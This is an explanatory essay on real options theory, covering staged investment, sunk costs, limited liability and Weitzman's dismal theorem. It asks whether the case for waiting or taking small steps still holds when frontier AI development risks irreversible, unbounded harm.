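# Real options reasoning and its limits when failure is irreversible: the case of frontier AI

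## What a real option is and why waiting has value

Real options theory is the branch of finance and economics that puts a value on being able to decide later. For example, a landowner can leave gold in the ground while the price is low, and the right to dig later is worth money even if digging today would lose money. Economists have developed the theory since the 1970s for factories, patents and mines. Its best-known lesson is that a firm should often wait, or start small, before making a commitment it cannot undo, even when the project already looks profitable. People now apply the same reasoning in debates about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at any given time, whose developers must decide how fast to build and release them while knowing little about what could go wrong.

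### Options on shares and options on factories

A financial call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price within a set period. If the share price rises above the fixed price, the holder can buy the share and gain the difference. If it does not, the holder can let the option lapse and lose only what they paid for it.

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, extended the idea from shares to the assets of ordinary companies. Myers, a finance scholar at MIT, wanted to explain why firms borrow less than the tax advantages of debt would suggest. Myers began by observing that part of a firm's market value comes from projects it has not begun and may never begin. Each such project works like a call option on a real asset, with the future investment as the exercise price. Myers called these "real options" in the journal version, *Determinants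 of corporate borrowing* (1977).

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a later action at a known cost once the holder knows more. Exercising the option means taking the action, which uses the option up. Besides options to invest, Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, list options to expand or shrink a plant, to switch suppliers and to leave a market. They apply the word "right" strictly. A patent gives a firm a claim on a later opportunity that other firms lack, but a set of small experiments may not. A firm that regulators or contracts oblige to keep investing does not hold an option.

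A sunk cost is money the spender cannot get back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. When demand for steel falls, the owner can sell the plant only to another steel company, which has little reason to pay much for it. Net present value (NPV) is a project's expected future gains minus its costs, both discounted to today's money. Business schools teach that a firm should invest if the NPV is positive. Pindyck argues that this rule goes wrong when the cost is sunk and the firm could invest later instead.

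### The widget factory

Pindyck illustrates the value of waiting with an imaginary factory that costs $800, can be built instantly and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. The interest rate is 10 percent, and a firm that builds the factory cannot get its $800 back.

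If the firm builds now, it collects $100 at once and, on average, $100 in every later year. That stream is worth $1,100 today. Subtracting the $800 cost leaves an NPV of $300, so by the usual rule the firm should build.

If the firm waits a year and the price rises, a factory will be worth $1,650, and the firm will build one and gain $850. If the price falls, a factory will be worth only $550, less than it costs, and the firm will stay out. An even chance of gaining $850 a year from now is worth $425 divided by 1.1, or $386, today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, and this difference is the value of being able to decide next year.

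Pindyck also reaches the answer with a method that works in harder cases. Before it builds, the firm owns an option worth $386. Building gives up that option, so the full cost of the factory is $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. A firm that had to build today or never would have no option to lose, so it should build.

The firm should build at once if construction costs less than $642 or the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent, because the income it would lose by waiting then outweighs the protection that waiting offers. The case for waiting does not depend on the firm being averse to risk. Pindyck finds that the firm should wait even if it can hedge the price risk on a futures market.

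### Why only the bad news counts

The $86 comes entirely from the chance that the price falls. Splitting each plan into its parts, all in today's dollars, makes this visible:

| | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| This year's widget | 100 | 0 |
| Later widgets, if the price rises to $150 | 750 | 750 |
| Later widgets, if the price falls to $50 | 250 | 0 |
| Expected building cost | −800 | −364 |
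| Total | 300 | 386 |

The $750 cancels out of the comparison, because if the price rises the firm ends up with a factory under either plan. Doubling the good price from $150 to $300 adds another $750 to both plans, so waiting is still worth $86 more. Raising only the bad price, from $50 to $70, reverses the decision, because building now is then worth $400 and waiting is still worth $386.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into a general rule. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that later news will show the investment to be a mistake, times the expected size of that mistake. In the widget case, waiting a year forfeits $100 of income but saves about $73 of interest on the $800, so it costs about $27. If the price falls, the firm that invested owns a factory worth $250 less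 than it cost. Multiplied by its 50% probability, that loss is about $114 in today's money. The difference, before rounding, is the same $86. The journal version, Bernanke (1983), is the usual reference for what economists call the bad news principle.

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz 2004) extends the reasoning beyond two dates and two prices by letting profits move up or down a step every period without end. It compares entering a market now with entering when profits next reach one step higher. Both plans earn the same discounted profits from that higher step onward, so the choice depends only on the profit earned in the meantime and the saving from paying the entry cost later. A regulation that reduces profits only when they are high therefore makes the project worth less but doesn't change the best time to enter. An experiment with students and professional traders, described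 in *Investment under Uncertainty*, provides some evidence that people reason this way, since their choices were broadly in line with the theory.

The cancelling works only if the good outcome is still available to a firm that waited. If a rival could take the widget market in the meantime, the $750 would no longer belong in the right-hand column, and the size of the prize would matter again.

### How far above cost a project should be

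Real prices do not settle down after a year. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) solves the case in which prices never settle. The value of the finished project, V, follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard model for share prices, which means it moves at random in steps proportional to its size. The cost, I, stays fixed, and the firm may invest at any time.

The firm needs a target, a level C that V must reach before it invests. A higher target means a larger gain, C − I, that arrives later and perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel use the fact that a dollar which arrives when V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^b dollars today, where b is a number greater than 1. The investment opportunity is therefore worth

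(C − I) × (V/C)^b

and the target that makes this as large as possible is

C = b/(b − 1) × I.

Because b is greater than 1, C is always greater than I, and a project that merely covers its cost is not yet worth starting. In Pindyck's version of the model,

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate, δ, is the finished project's yearly income as a share of its value. The firm forgoes this income while it waits.

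If r and δ are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, b is exactly 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If volatility is 40 percent, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. Both thresholds are far above the NPV rule's, and they don't require unusual assumptions. Pindyck considers volatility of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects. At 20 percent volatility, an opportunity with an NPV of exactly zero is worth 25 cents for every dollar of construction cost, because the firm can wait and see.

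Higher volatility raises the threshold even though good news cancels out, because it makes the possible falls larger as well as the possible rises. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold. With volatility back at 20 percent, raising the payout rate from 4 to 8 percent lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.4 times the cost. If the payout rate were zero, the firm would never invest, since it would lose nothing by waiting. McDonald and Siegel also allow for a constant chance that V drops permanently to zero, which ends the opportunity. With 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent payout rate, adding a 4 percent yearly chance of such a drop lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost.

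All of this assumes that the firm can recover none of its investment. In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) point out that a firm able to sell up after bad news also holds an option to sell, which makes early investment more attractive. In the widget factory example, if someone would pay $740 for the plant after the widget price fell, building now would be exactly as good as waiting, and at any higher resale price the firm should build today. Waiting has value because the firm can invest later, and irreversibility matters because it removes the option to sell, which would otherwise offset that value.

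### Two meanings of "irreversible"

So far, "irreversible" has described an investment whose cost cannot be recovered. If the price falls to $50, the builder owns a factory worth $550 that cost $800. The loss is limited, and the builder can still run the factory, close it or try another business. Economists usually use the word this way, including when they write about AI. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a real-options model of companies adopting AI, deployment is irreversible because the company cannot recover the implementation cost.

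An irreversible failure is one that nobody can undo and after which the decision-maker can no longer adjust. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) draws a similar distinction for environmental policy. Economists who write about options use "irreversibility" to mean sunk costs, while others use it to mean that restoring the earlier state is impossible or at best extremely difficult. Sunstein adds that permanence alone does not justify special precaution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and calls for none. The boundary between reversible and irreversible harm may also be gradual, with the cost of repair rising until it becomes prohibitive.

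In McDonald and Siegel's opening example, a government is planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would damage the ecology irreversibly, while a decision to postpone it is easy to reverse. They add the value of the lost park to the cost of construction and apply their rule as before. This is reasonable for a canal, because the government survives its mistake and can put some figure on the loss. It is much less reasonable for a harm that has no known limit, or one that removes the people who would have learned from it. Bernanke's rule requires an estimate of how large the mistake would be, and every calculation above assumes that someone will be there the next year to look at the price and choose.

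Some of the harms that worry AI researchers are of this kind. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to *2026 international safety report*, a summary of the 2026 edition by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible. Option theory can deal with a very expensive recovery, but an impossible one is a different problem.

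Not every AI catastrophe is an irreversible failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not count even severe disruption as permanent loss if people can preserve or recover human existence, enough civilizational capacity and meaningful agency. The chance of permanent loss through catastrophe is then the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that no recovery follows it. If, purely for illustration, the first were 5 percent and the second 20 percent, the product would be 1 percent. Anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible should also explain why there would be no realistic way to recover.

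Frontier AI developers often make irreversible investments in data centres and training runs, and option theory is quite useful here. Some of these decisions may also risk irreversible failure. The question is whether the reasoning for waiting, or for taking a small step and then reassessing, still holds when that step could leave no one able to reassess.

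## Why staged investment pays and the four conditions it needs

The owner of the widget factory could learn next year's price by doing nothing. Other investors can learn what they need only by starting work. A drug company, for example, finds out how hard a drug is to develop by trying to develop it. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, showed that uncertainty favours waiting in the first case and starting in the second.

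Technical uncertainty is doubt about how much time, effort and material a project will take. A firm can reduce it only by doing the work, and knows the full cost only when the project is complete. Outside uncertainty, which Pindyck calls input cost uncertainty, is doubt about things the firm does not control, such as wages, the price of materials and government regulations. These change whether or not the firm is building, so it can resolve this uncertainty by waiting.

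### Two projects that cost $3 on average

Pindyck illustrates technical uncertainty with a project whose first phase costs $1. After that phase, the project is equally likely to be finished or to need a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.8, but its expected cost is $3. A firm that had to complete the project should therefore turn it down, because its NPV would be −$0.2.

A firm that can stop after phase one does better. If phase two proves necessary, the firm will not spend $4 to obtain $2.8, so it stops and loses the $1 it has already spent. If phase two is not needed, the firm gains $1.8. The NPV is now −1 + 0.5 × 2.8, or +$0.4, so the firm should start. The right to stop adds $0.6 because it gives the firm a 50% chance of avoiding a $1.2 loss on phase two. Waiting would not help here, because the firm can learn whether phase two is needed only by doing phase one.

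Pindyck illustrates outside uncertainty with a project worth $3.2 that costs $3 today. Next period the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is zero. Investing now has an NPV of $0.2. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, so its expected gain is 0.5 × (3.2 − 2), or $0.6. As with the widget factory, the firm should wait. Waiting is worth even more if construction costs tend to rise and fall with the stock market, because investors then discount future costs more heavily. If they discount the cost at 25 percent, waiting is worth $0.8.

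In both examples the gain comes from being able to refuse a bad purchase. In the two-phase project, the firm must spend $1 to find out whether the purchase is bad, and the information is worth more than that. In the moving-cost example, a firm that waits gets the information for free.

Pindyck's full model puts both kinds of uncertainty into one equation. Let K be the expected cost of finishing the project and I the rate at which the firm is spending. Over a short time dt, K changes by

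dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz + γK dw

where dz and dw are independent random shocks. The first term is ordinary progress, since every dollar spent leaves a dollar less to spend. The second is technical uncertainty, and its size depends on I. If the firm stops spending, I is zero and the term vanishes. The third is outside uncertainty, which continues whatever the firm does.

The firm should invest as long as K, the expected cost of finishing the project, is below a cutoff. With only technical uncertainty and an interest rate of zero, the cutoff is (1 + β²/2) × V, where V is the value of the finished project. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half its expected value, β² is 0.4, and the firm should start a project even if it expects the cost to exceed the project's value by up to 20 percent.

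Outside uncertainty lowers the cutoff, usually by much more than technical uncertainty raises it. At 5 percent interest, a project worth $10 million on which the firm can spend at most $2 million a year has a cutoff of $8.9 million if there is no uncertainty. Yearly outside fluctuations of 20 percent reduce the cutoff to $4.9 million, while technical uncertainty of nearly half the expected cost raises it only to $10.7 million. Pindyck expects technical uncertainty to dominate mainly in research and development.

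### When a losing project is worth starting

The insight that a project with a negative NPV can be worth starting comes from Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. They considered projects in which the investor pays as the work proceeds, collects the benefit only at the end and can stop at any point. For example, an oil company may expect to lose money on a field and still pay for a seismic test, because the test may reveal that a well would be profitable.

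Their rule compares the expected cost of finishing, C, with the expected benefit, μ, and the standard deviation of that benefit, σ. The investor should go on if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ, and it grows with σ. Suppose a firm expects to spend $100 million finishing a project and to earn $50 million from it. If σ is $100 million, the right-hand side is about $114 million and the firm should continue. If σ is $50 million, the right-hand side is about $76 million and the firm should stop. Even a project with an expected benefit of zero is worth starting if σ is more than about 1.25 times C. The formula depends on some convenient assumptions, above all that uncertainty about the benefit shrinks in step with the remaining cost.

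Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied this rule to a real decision. After the 1973 oil embargo, US officials had discussed a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal, although cost estimates ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. Weitzman and colleagues thought the government should ask whether to pay for one more stage, rather than whether to commit to the whole programme. In their main case, $10 billion of subsidies would lead after ten years to an industry producing a million barrels a day. They calculated that the government should keep paying as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. The possibility of stopping made the programme worth beginning, even though the money might look wasted if the government did stop. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as continuous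 review.

Dividing the payments is not enough by itself. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied a factory built in steps while its finished value rises and falls for reasons outside the firm. Each payment buys an option on the next one, but the firm learns nothing by making it. In their main example, a firm with $5 million left to spend, at no more than $1 million a year, should wait until a finished factory would be worth $9.49 million, partly because the income is still years away. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, likewise argue that flexibility in business strategy comes from being able to abandon a project, not from replacing one large payment with many small ones.

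### Nuclear plants in the early 1980s

Most large projects involve both kinds of uncertainty. Pindyck's test case was the choice US utilities faced at the end of 1982, about three years after the Three Mile Island accident, when the cost of nuclear plants was rising sharply. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected to spend $1,435 on average to build it over roughly ten years.

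Pindyck estimated technical uncertainty from the differences in expected cost between plants in the same year, and outside uncertainty from how the average changed from year to year. Most of the outside uncertainty came from regulators changing the rules. The table gives the highest expected cost, in dollars per kilowatt, at which a utility should build.

| Yearly outside uncertainty | No technical uncertainty | Technical uncertainty of 17% | Technical uncertainty of 46% |
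|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,550 | 1,609 | 1,881 |
| 7% | 1,251 | 1,260 | 1,293 |
| 20% | 867 | 871 | 887 |

In Pindyck's calculation, the average plant was worth building at every level of technical uncertainty if there was no outside uncertainty. With outside uncertainty of just 7 percent, it was better to wait and see what the regulators would do. At 20 percent, a utility should have stopped work on an average plant that was about 40 percent complete. Pindyck used a range because the 7 percent figure comes from only six years of data. The calculation also assumes that a utility could stop work at no cost and resume later.

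Some utilities did cancel plants at the time. The average figures can justify abandoning a plant that was 10 percent complete, as two of the cancelled units were. They cannot justify cancelling the Zimmer plant, which was more than 90 percent complete, unless finishing it would have cost far more than finishing the average plant.

Developers of frontier AI also face both kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about how a larger model will behave is mostly technical, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. Regulations, chip prices and other people's safety research change over time, whatever a single developer does. A developer who says we can only learn by building and a critic who says we will know more if we wait may both be right if they are talking about different unknowns.

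### From formula to rule of thumb

Managers moved in small steps before anyone gave them a financial reason to. In the late 1970s the management scholar J. B. Quinn studied how ten large corporations changed their strategies. He concluded that top managers moved step by step on purpose, an approach he called logical incrementalism. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Strategic Change*, the last article in Quinn's series, they did so to get better information, reduce uncertainty and avoid settling a question too soon. They also needed time to overcome resistance and win commitment inside the company.

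Bowman and Hurry (1993), in *Strategy Through the Option Lens*, gave incremental choice a basis in financial economics. They started from the intuition that people try to keep their options open when they cannot foresee the future. In their view, a firm makes a small investment partly to acquire the right to make a larger one. They also described what Trigeorgis and Reuer call shadow options, opportunities that a firm's earlier investments have created but its managers have not yet noticed.

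Real options reasoning applies this logic as a rule of thumb, without calculating an option price. Trigeorgis and Reuer summarise its usual advice: take on more uncertain projects, invest in stages, leave room to change course and hold many small bets at once. Skipping the calculation is convenient, because managers can rarely estimate the inputs the formulas require, but it also makes the assumptions behind the formulas easy to forget. Taking on more uncertain projects is good advice only for someone whose losses have a limit, as McGrath and Nerkar (2004) state explicitly in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*.

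McGrath and Nerkar also looked for signs that companies behave this way. They examined pharmaceutical patents from 1979 to 1995, focusing on 31 leading firms, and treated a firm's entry into a new technical area as buying an option. They expected firms to enter more readily when the area offered a wider scope of opportunity, and less readily when they already had many earlier options to look after. The firms' investments were consistent with options logic, which gives the theory some support, though patents don't reveal how managers reasoned.

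### A company deciding whether to adopt AI

The logic applies well to businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. Gaurav Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, published in September 2026, compares deploying an AI system now, running a limited pilot and waiting. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses that the subject could affect its holdings.

In the model, a company's yearly gain from using AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the best available AI. Skill starts at 0.8 and quality at 1. Full deployment has a sunk cost of 2. Quality will rise next year to an uncertain level, 1.8 on average. A company that deploys now captures only part of the improvement, because it has built its systems around today's models. A pilot costs 0.12, brings in no income and raises skill from 0.8 to 1.2.

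After waiting, the company will deploy only if quality has risen above 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 equals the cost of 2. After a pilot, it will deploy if quality is above about 1.67, which is below the average forecast. When a deployed system captures a fifth of later improvements, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and the pilot 0.117. The pilot would still be better than waiting if it cost up to about 0.22. If a deployed system could capture four fifths of later improvements, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and the company should deploy immediately.

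Faster progress can be a reason to delay deployment. If expected quality next year is 2.4 instead of 1.8, and a deployed system still captures only a fifth of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.726 and immediate deployment 0.016. All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies.

Unlike phase one of Pindyck's project, the pilot in this model gives the company no new information, because its effect on skill is known in advance. The new information is about the quality of AI and comes from outside. Tewari therefore combines a reason to start (building skill) with a reason to wait (seeing what the next models can do). The company can lose no more than the cost of the pilot, and it may decline to go further. The model leaves out any harm the pilot might do to customers or others, which is reasonable for a small trial of a product that someone else has already built and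 tested.

### The argument and its four conditions

The case for staged commitment can now be written as an argument with four premises:

1. A stage can lose only a bounded amount.
2. It brings information before the next commitment.
3. The investor can stop after bad news, and will.
4. The opportunity survives while the investor learns.

If all four conditions hold, an investor can sensibly start a project that would be a mistake to commit to in full. Pindyck's two-phase project meets all four, so removing each in turn shows what goes wrong without it.

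**Bounded loss.** The most the firm can lose is the $1 it spends on phase one. Suppose phase one also carried a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $50. The expected loss of $0.5 would reduce the project's value from +$0.4 to −$0.1, so the firm should not start. The right to stop would not help, because the accident would happen during the stage meant to provide the warning. If nobody knows how large the harm could be, the firm cannot calculate the project's value.

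**Information in time.** If the firm had to pay for the second phase before finding out whether it was necessary, the project would be worth −$0.2 again, and the firm would have paid in two instalments for something it should have refused. A small first stage is therefore useful only if it reveals something about the larger stage before the firm pays for it. A cheap trial that would go well however the larger project turned out does not help the firm decide whether to continue.

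**Stopping.** Ignoring a warning loses the firm as much money as never receiving one. If the firm has a probability q of continuing when it should stop, the project is worth 0.4 − 0.6q, so it is worth starting unless the firm fails to stop more than two times in three. The firm can fail this often only because the second phase is not very expensive. If that phase cost $40 instead of $4, the project would still be worth $0.4 to a firm that always stopped, but a failure rate of just over 2 percent would make it lose money. The worse the outcome of continuing, the more reliably the firm has to stop. Tewari recommends deciding beforehand which results would lead the company to deploy and which would lead it to give up. Management scholars disagree about how strict such rules should be.

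**Survival of the opportunity.** Phase one pays only if the $2.8 is still available afterward. If a rival might take it first, the firm should start only when its chance of keeping the opportunity is above about 71 percent. *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, by McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, argues that an option has value only if there is some prospect of exclusive access to the results.

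A rival can give a firm a reason to invest now rather than wait. In Pindyck's example of the moving cost, waiting is worth $0.6 and investing now is worth $0.2, so waiting is better only if the opportunity has more than a one in three chance of still being there afterwards. If the chance is lower, the firm should invest at once, before it knows what the cost will be. A frontier AI developer may face both a rival, which can be a reason to commit early and in full, and a possible accident whose damage has no known limit, which is a reason not to begin.

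## Bounded losses and who bears them

An investor can benefit from uncertainty when its losses are capped. Suppose a firm pays $1 for the right to buy a mine next year for $10, and the mine will then be worth either $8 or $12, with equal probability. The firm will buy only if the mine is worth $12, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $2, and the right is worth the $1 it cost. If the mine will instead be worth either $5 or $15, its average value is still $10, but the firm has a 50% chance of gaining $5, and the right is worth $2.50. In both cases the firm can lose at most $1. If the firm had promised to buy the mine, the wider spread would not raise its average gain, and its worst loss would grow from $2 to $5.

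McGrath (1999), in *Falling Forward*, used this asymmetry to defend entrepreneurial failure. New businesses often fail, and McGrath thought theories of entrepreneurship had an "anti-failure bias". The paper argued that entrepreneurs should pursue ventures whose results vary widely, but invest only while conditions are favourable. Their failures then cost little, and one large success can pay for many of them.

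Experienced entrepreneurs often use a simpler rule, which *Affordable Loss* (Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues, 2009) describes. A founder may have no idea what a new venture could earn, but knows the most they could lose is what they put in. They therefore decide how much they can afford and are willing to lose, and keep the venture within that limit. In the research the paper reviews, expert entrepreneurs paid more attention to possible losses than novices or corporate managers did.

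Both pieces of advice assume that the money invested is the whole loss, so they make sense for someone opening a restaurant with their own savings. A frontier AI developer can probably forecast next year's revenue better than the worst harm its next model might cause, and much of that harm could fall on people who invested nothing.

### A project that can hurt other people

Pindyck's two-phase project is worth $0.4 if phase one cannot cause an accident. Now suppose that, with probability p, it causes one that does harm D to other people and ends the project. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the project is worth

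0.4 − p(1.4 + D)

because the accident destroys the $1.4 that the firm expected to earn, on top of the harm D. If D is $100, the value is negative once p exceeds about 0.4 percent.

If victims can collect no more than $5 from the firm, the firm will put 5 in the formula instead of 100. The project then has a positive value for the firm until p reaches 6.25 percent.

| Chance of the accident | Value to the firm | Value to society |
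|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.34 | −0.61 |
| 5% | 0.08 | −4.67 |
| 6.25% | 0.00 | −5.94 |

The right-hand column leaves out any benefit the finished project would bring to people outside the firm. If that benefit were more than about $1.24, the project would be worth starting even with a 1 percent chance of the accident. AI developers often argue that their products will bring very large benefits of this kind. The firm's calculation cannot show whether such benefits justify the risk, because it includes neither them nor most of the harm.

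The gap between the two columns comes from limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose what they put into the company but no more. It works like an option. If the company owes less than it is worth, the owners pay and keep the company. If it owes more, they can hand over the company and leave the rest of the bill unpaid. In the example, the firm's share of the harm is

D − max(D − 5, 0)

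and the second term is the payoff of an option to pass on any loss above $5. Society has written this option, much as an insurer writes a policy, but it collects no premium. At a 1 percent chance of the accident the option is worth 1 percent of $95, or $0.95, which is the whole difference between +0.34 and −0.61.

Like other options, this one gains value as the possible outcomes become more extreme. If the accident did $1,000 of harm, the project would cost society $9.61 on average, while the firm would still expect to gain $0.34. The firm also has too little reason to pay for safety. In the original example, preventing the accident would be worth $1.01 to society but $0.06 to the firm, so the firm would refuse to buy a $0.10 safeguard. Following McGrath's advice to pursue high-variance outcomes would still be profitable for this firm, partly because other people would bear the worst losses.

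A government could close the gap by requiring insurance. An insurer would charge at least $0.95 to cover the harm above $5, and the firm would then turn the project down. This works only if the insurer can estimate the chance of the accident and pay the claim.

### Small positions and large losses

McGrath and colleagues point out that the limit on the loss from a single option may not protect an investor who holds many positions. Sophisticated traders balance the risks of one investment against those of another, and as a portfolio grows more complex, it may contain connections that nobody has noticed. Their example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that took pride in its option models and employed some of the people who had developed option theory, but collapsed in 1998 with enormous losses.

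For example, suppose an investor makes a hundred bets, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1. If the bets are independent, the investor loses $1 on average and has less than one chance in a thousand of losing more than $5. If a single event would make all the bets fail together, each bet looks the same when checked on its own and the average loss is still $1, but the investor has a 1 percent chance of losing $100.

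Even in ordinary business, operating in several countries may not limit a company's losses. Option theory suggests that it should, because the company can shift its activities when conditions change. But Reuer and Leiblein, cited by McGrath and colleagues, found no such reduction in downside risk and concluded that international investments are less flexible than they seem.

An AI model in wide use resembles the linked bets. Each copy may be doing a small job in which a mistake would cost a few dollars, but all the copies share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so they also share the same flaws. Releasing a model for a million small tasks therefore does not necessarily divide the risk into a million separate parts.

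### When the possible loss has no known limit

The calculations so far have required a figure for D. Martin Weitzman, who had helped devise the rule for starting research projects that look unprofitable, later examined what happens when nobody can supply one. His main example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is global warming. From a rough reading of the scientific literature, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 percent and above 20°C at 1 percent, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

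One of Weitzman's calculations shows how heavily a small chance of catastrophe can weigh. Let C be society's consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and let λ be the price society puts on its own survival. If λ is 1,000, society would want extra consumption worth 1 percent of today's level to accept a one in 100,000 chance of its own end. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, society's wellbeing is

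U = 1 + λ − 1/C

while it survives and zero if it does not. With λ at 1,000, wellbeing today is 1,000, and a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe reduces its expected value to 995. Society could give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk and be no worse off, because U is also 995 when C is one sixth.

The most consumption that society should give up depends heavily on λ. If λ is 100, which is roughly what studies of individual people imply, the limit is 33 percent. If λ is 10,000, the limit is 98 percent. Nobody has a good way to measure λ for a whole civilization.

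Weitzman's more general result also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities. If shocks to consumption follow a bell curve of known width, extreme shocks are so unlikely that an analyst can ignore them. In practice people must estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme events shrinks slowly as they become more extreme. If x is the size of a shock, measured as a fall in the logarithm of consumption, then for large x

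- the probability of the shock shrinks in proportion to x^−(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k reflects earlier knowledge;
- the value of an extra unit of consumption after the shock grows in proportion to e^(ηx), where η measures risk aversion.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of the two rises without limit, however many observations there are. The expected value of a little more future consumption is therefore infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Setting a minimum level of consumption, as the example with λ effectively does, makes the expected value finite, but a large enough λ can still make it arbitrarily large.

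Taking an unbounded loss literally seems to rule out everything. Weitzman raised this objection too, asking whether the principle would "freeze all progress". Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines that people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. The principle also gives no guidance when every choice carries some risk of disaster, since each then has an infinite expected loss.

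Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death. He also shows that a fat tail produces an infinite loss only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to the results of three widely used climate models. The results from two did not support the theorem, and those from the third supported it only at low discount rates.

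Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that one can always impose a limit but doubted that this solves the problem. He argued that the limit would be a very large number, something like the value of civilization, and that the recommended policy would depend on it. The range from 33 to 98 percent supports his argument.

Millner (2013) reviews the wider debate in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Some critics had noted that if the first unit of savings is infinitely valuable, society should save something, but not necessarily everything. Millner replies that this assumes people can safely carry wealth through the catastrophe, which may not be true. Millner finds it more convincing to replace the standard measure of wellbeing with one that gives finite answers, and shows that extreme outcomes then have much less influence for plausible parameter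 values. But even if each person regards catastrophe as finitely bad, society's combined valuation can be unbounded because the most risk-averse people may dominate the total, and how much weight to give them is an ethical question.

For AI, much depends on whether the probability of catastrophe is tiny. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2025) calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström does not conclude from this alone that such a risk is forbidden, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is a disputed method. But Häggström puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a risk of human extinction below 2 percent would not justify halting AI development. These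 are personal judgements, but people who distrust such calculations for tiny probabilities can still take a 2 percent chance seriously.

### What reducing the risk may be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) puts a finite price on the loss by treating it as a risk of death for people already alive. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, he points out, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP.

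How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's main case assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the figure is 8.3 percent. Both figures assume that society gives no weight to future generations. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, spending in the main case rises to 29.5 percent.

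Spending nothing on safety is best if ξ × T × W is less than 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what removing all of that risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If safety spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and society should spend nothing.

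Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Even a serious risk may not justify much spending if nobody knows how to reduce it, so evidence on whether safety research works matters a great deal. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and treats the choice between faster growth and lower risk in separate work.

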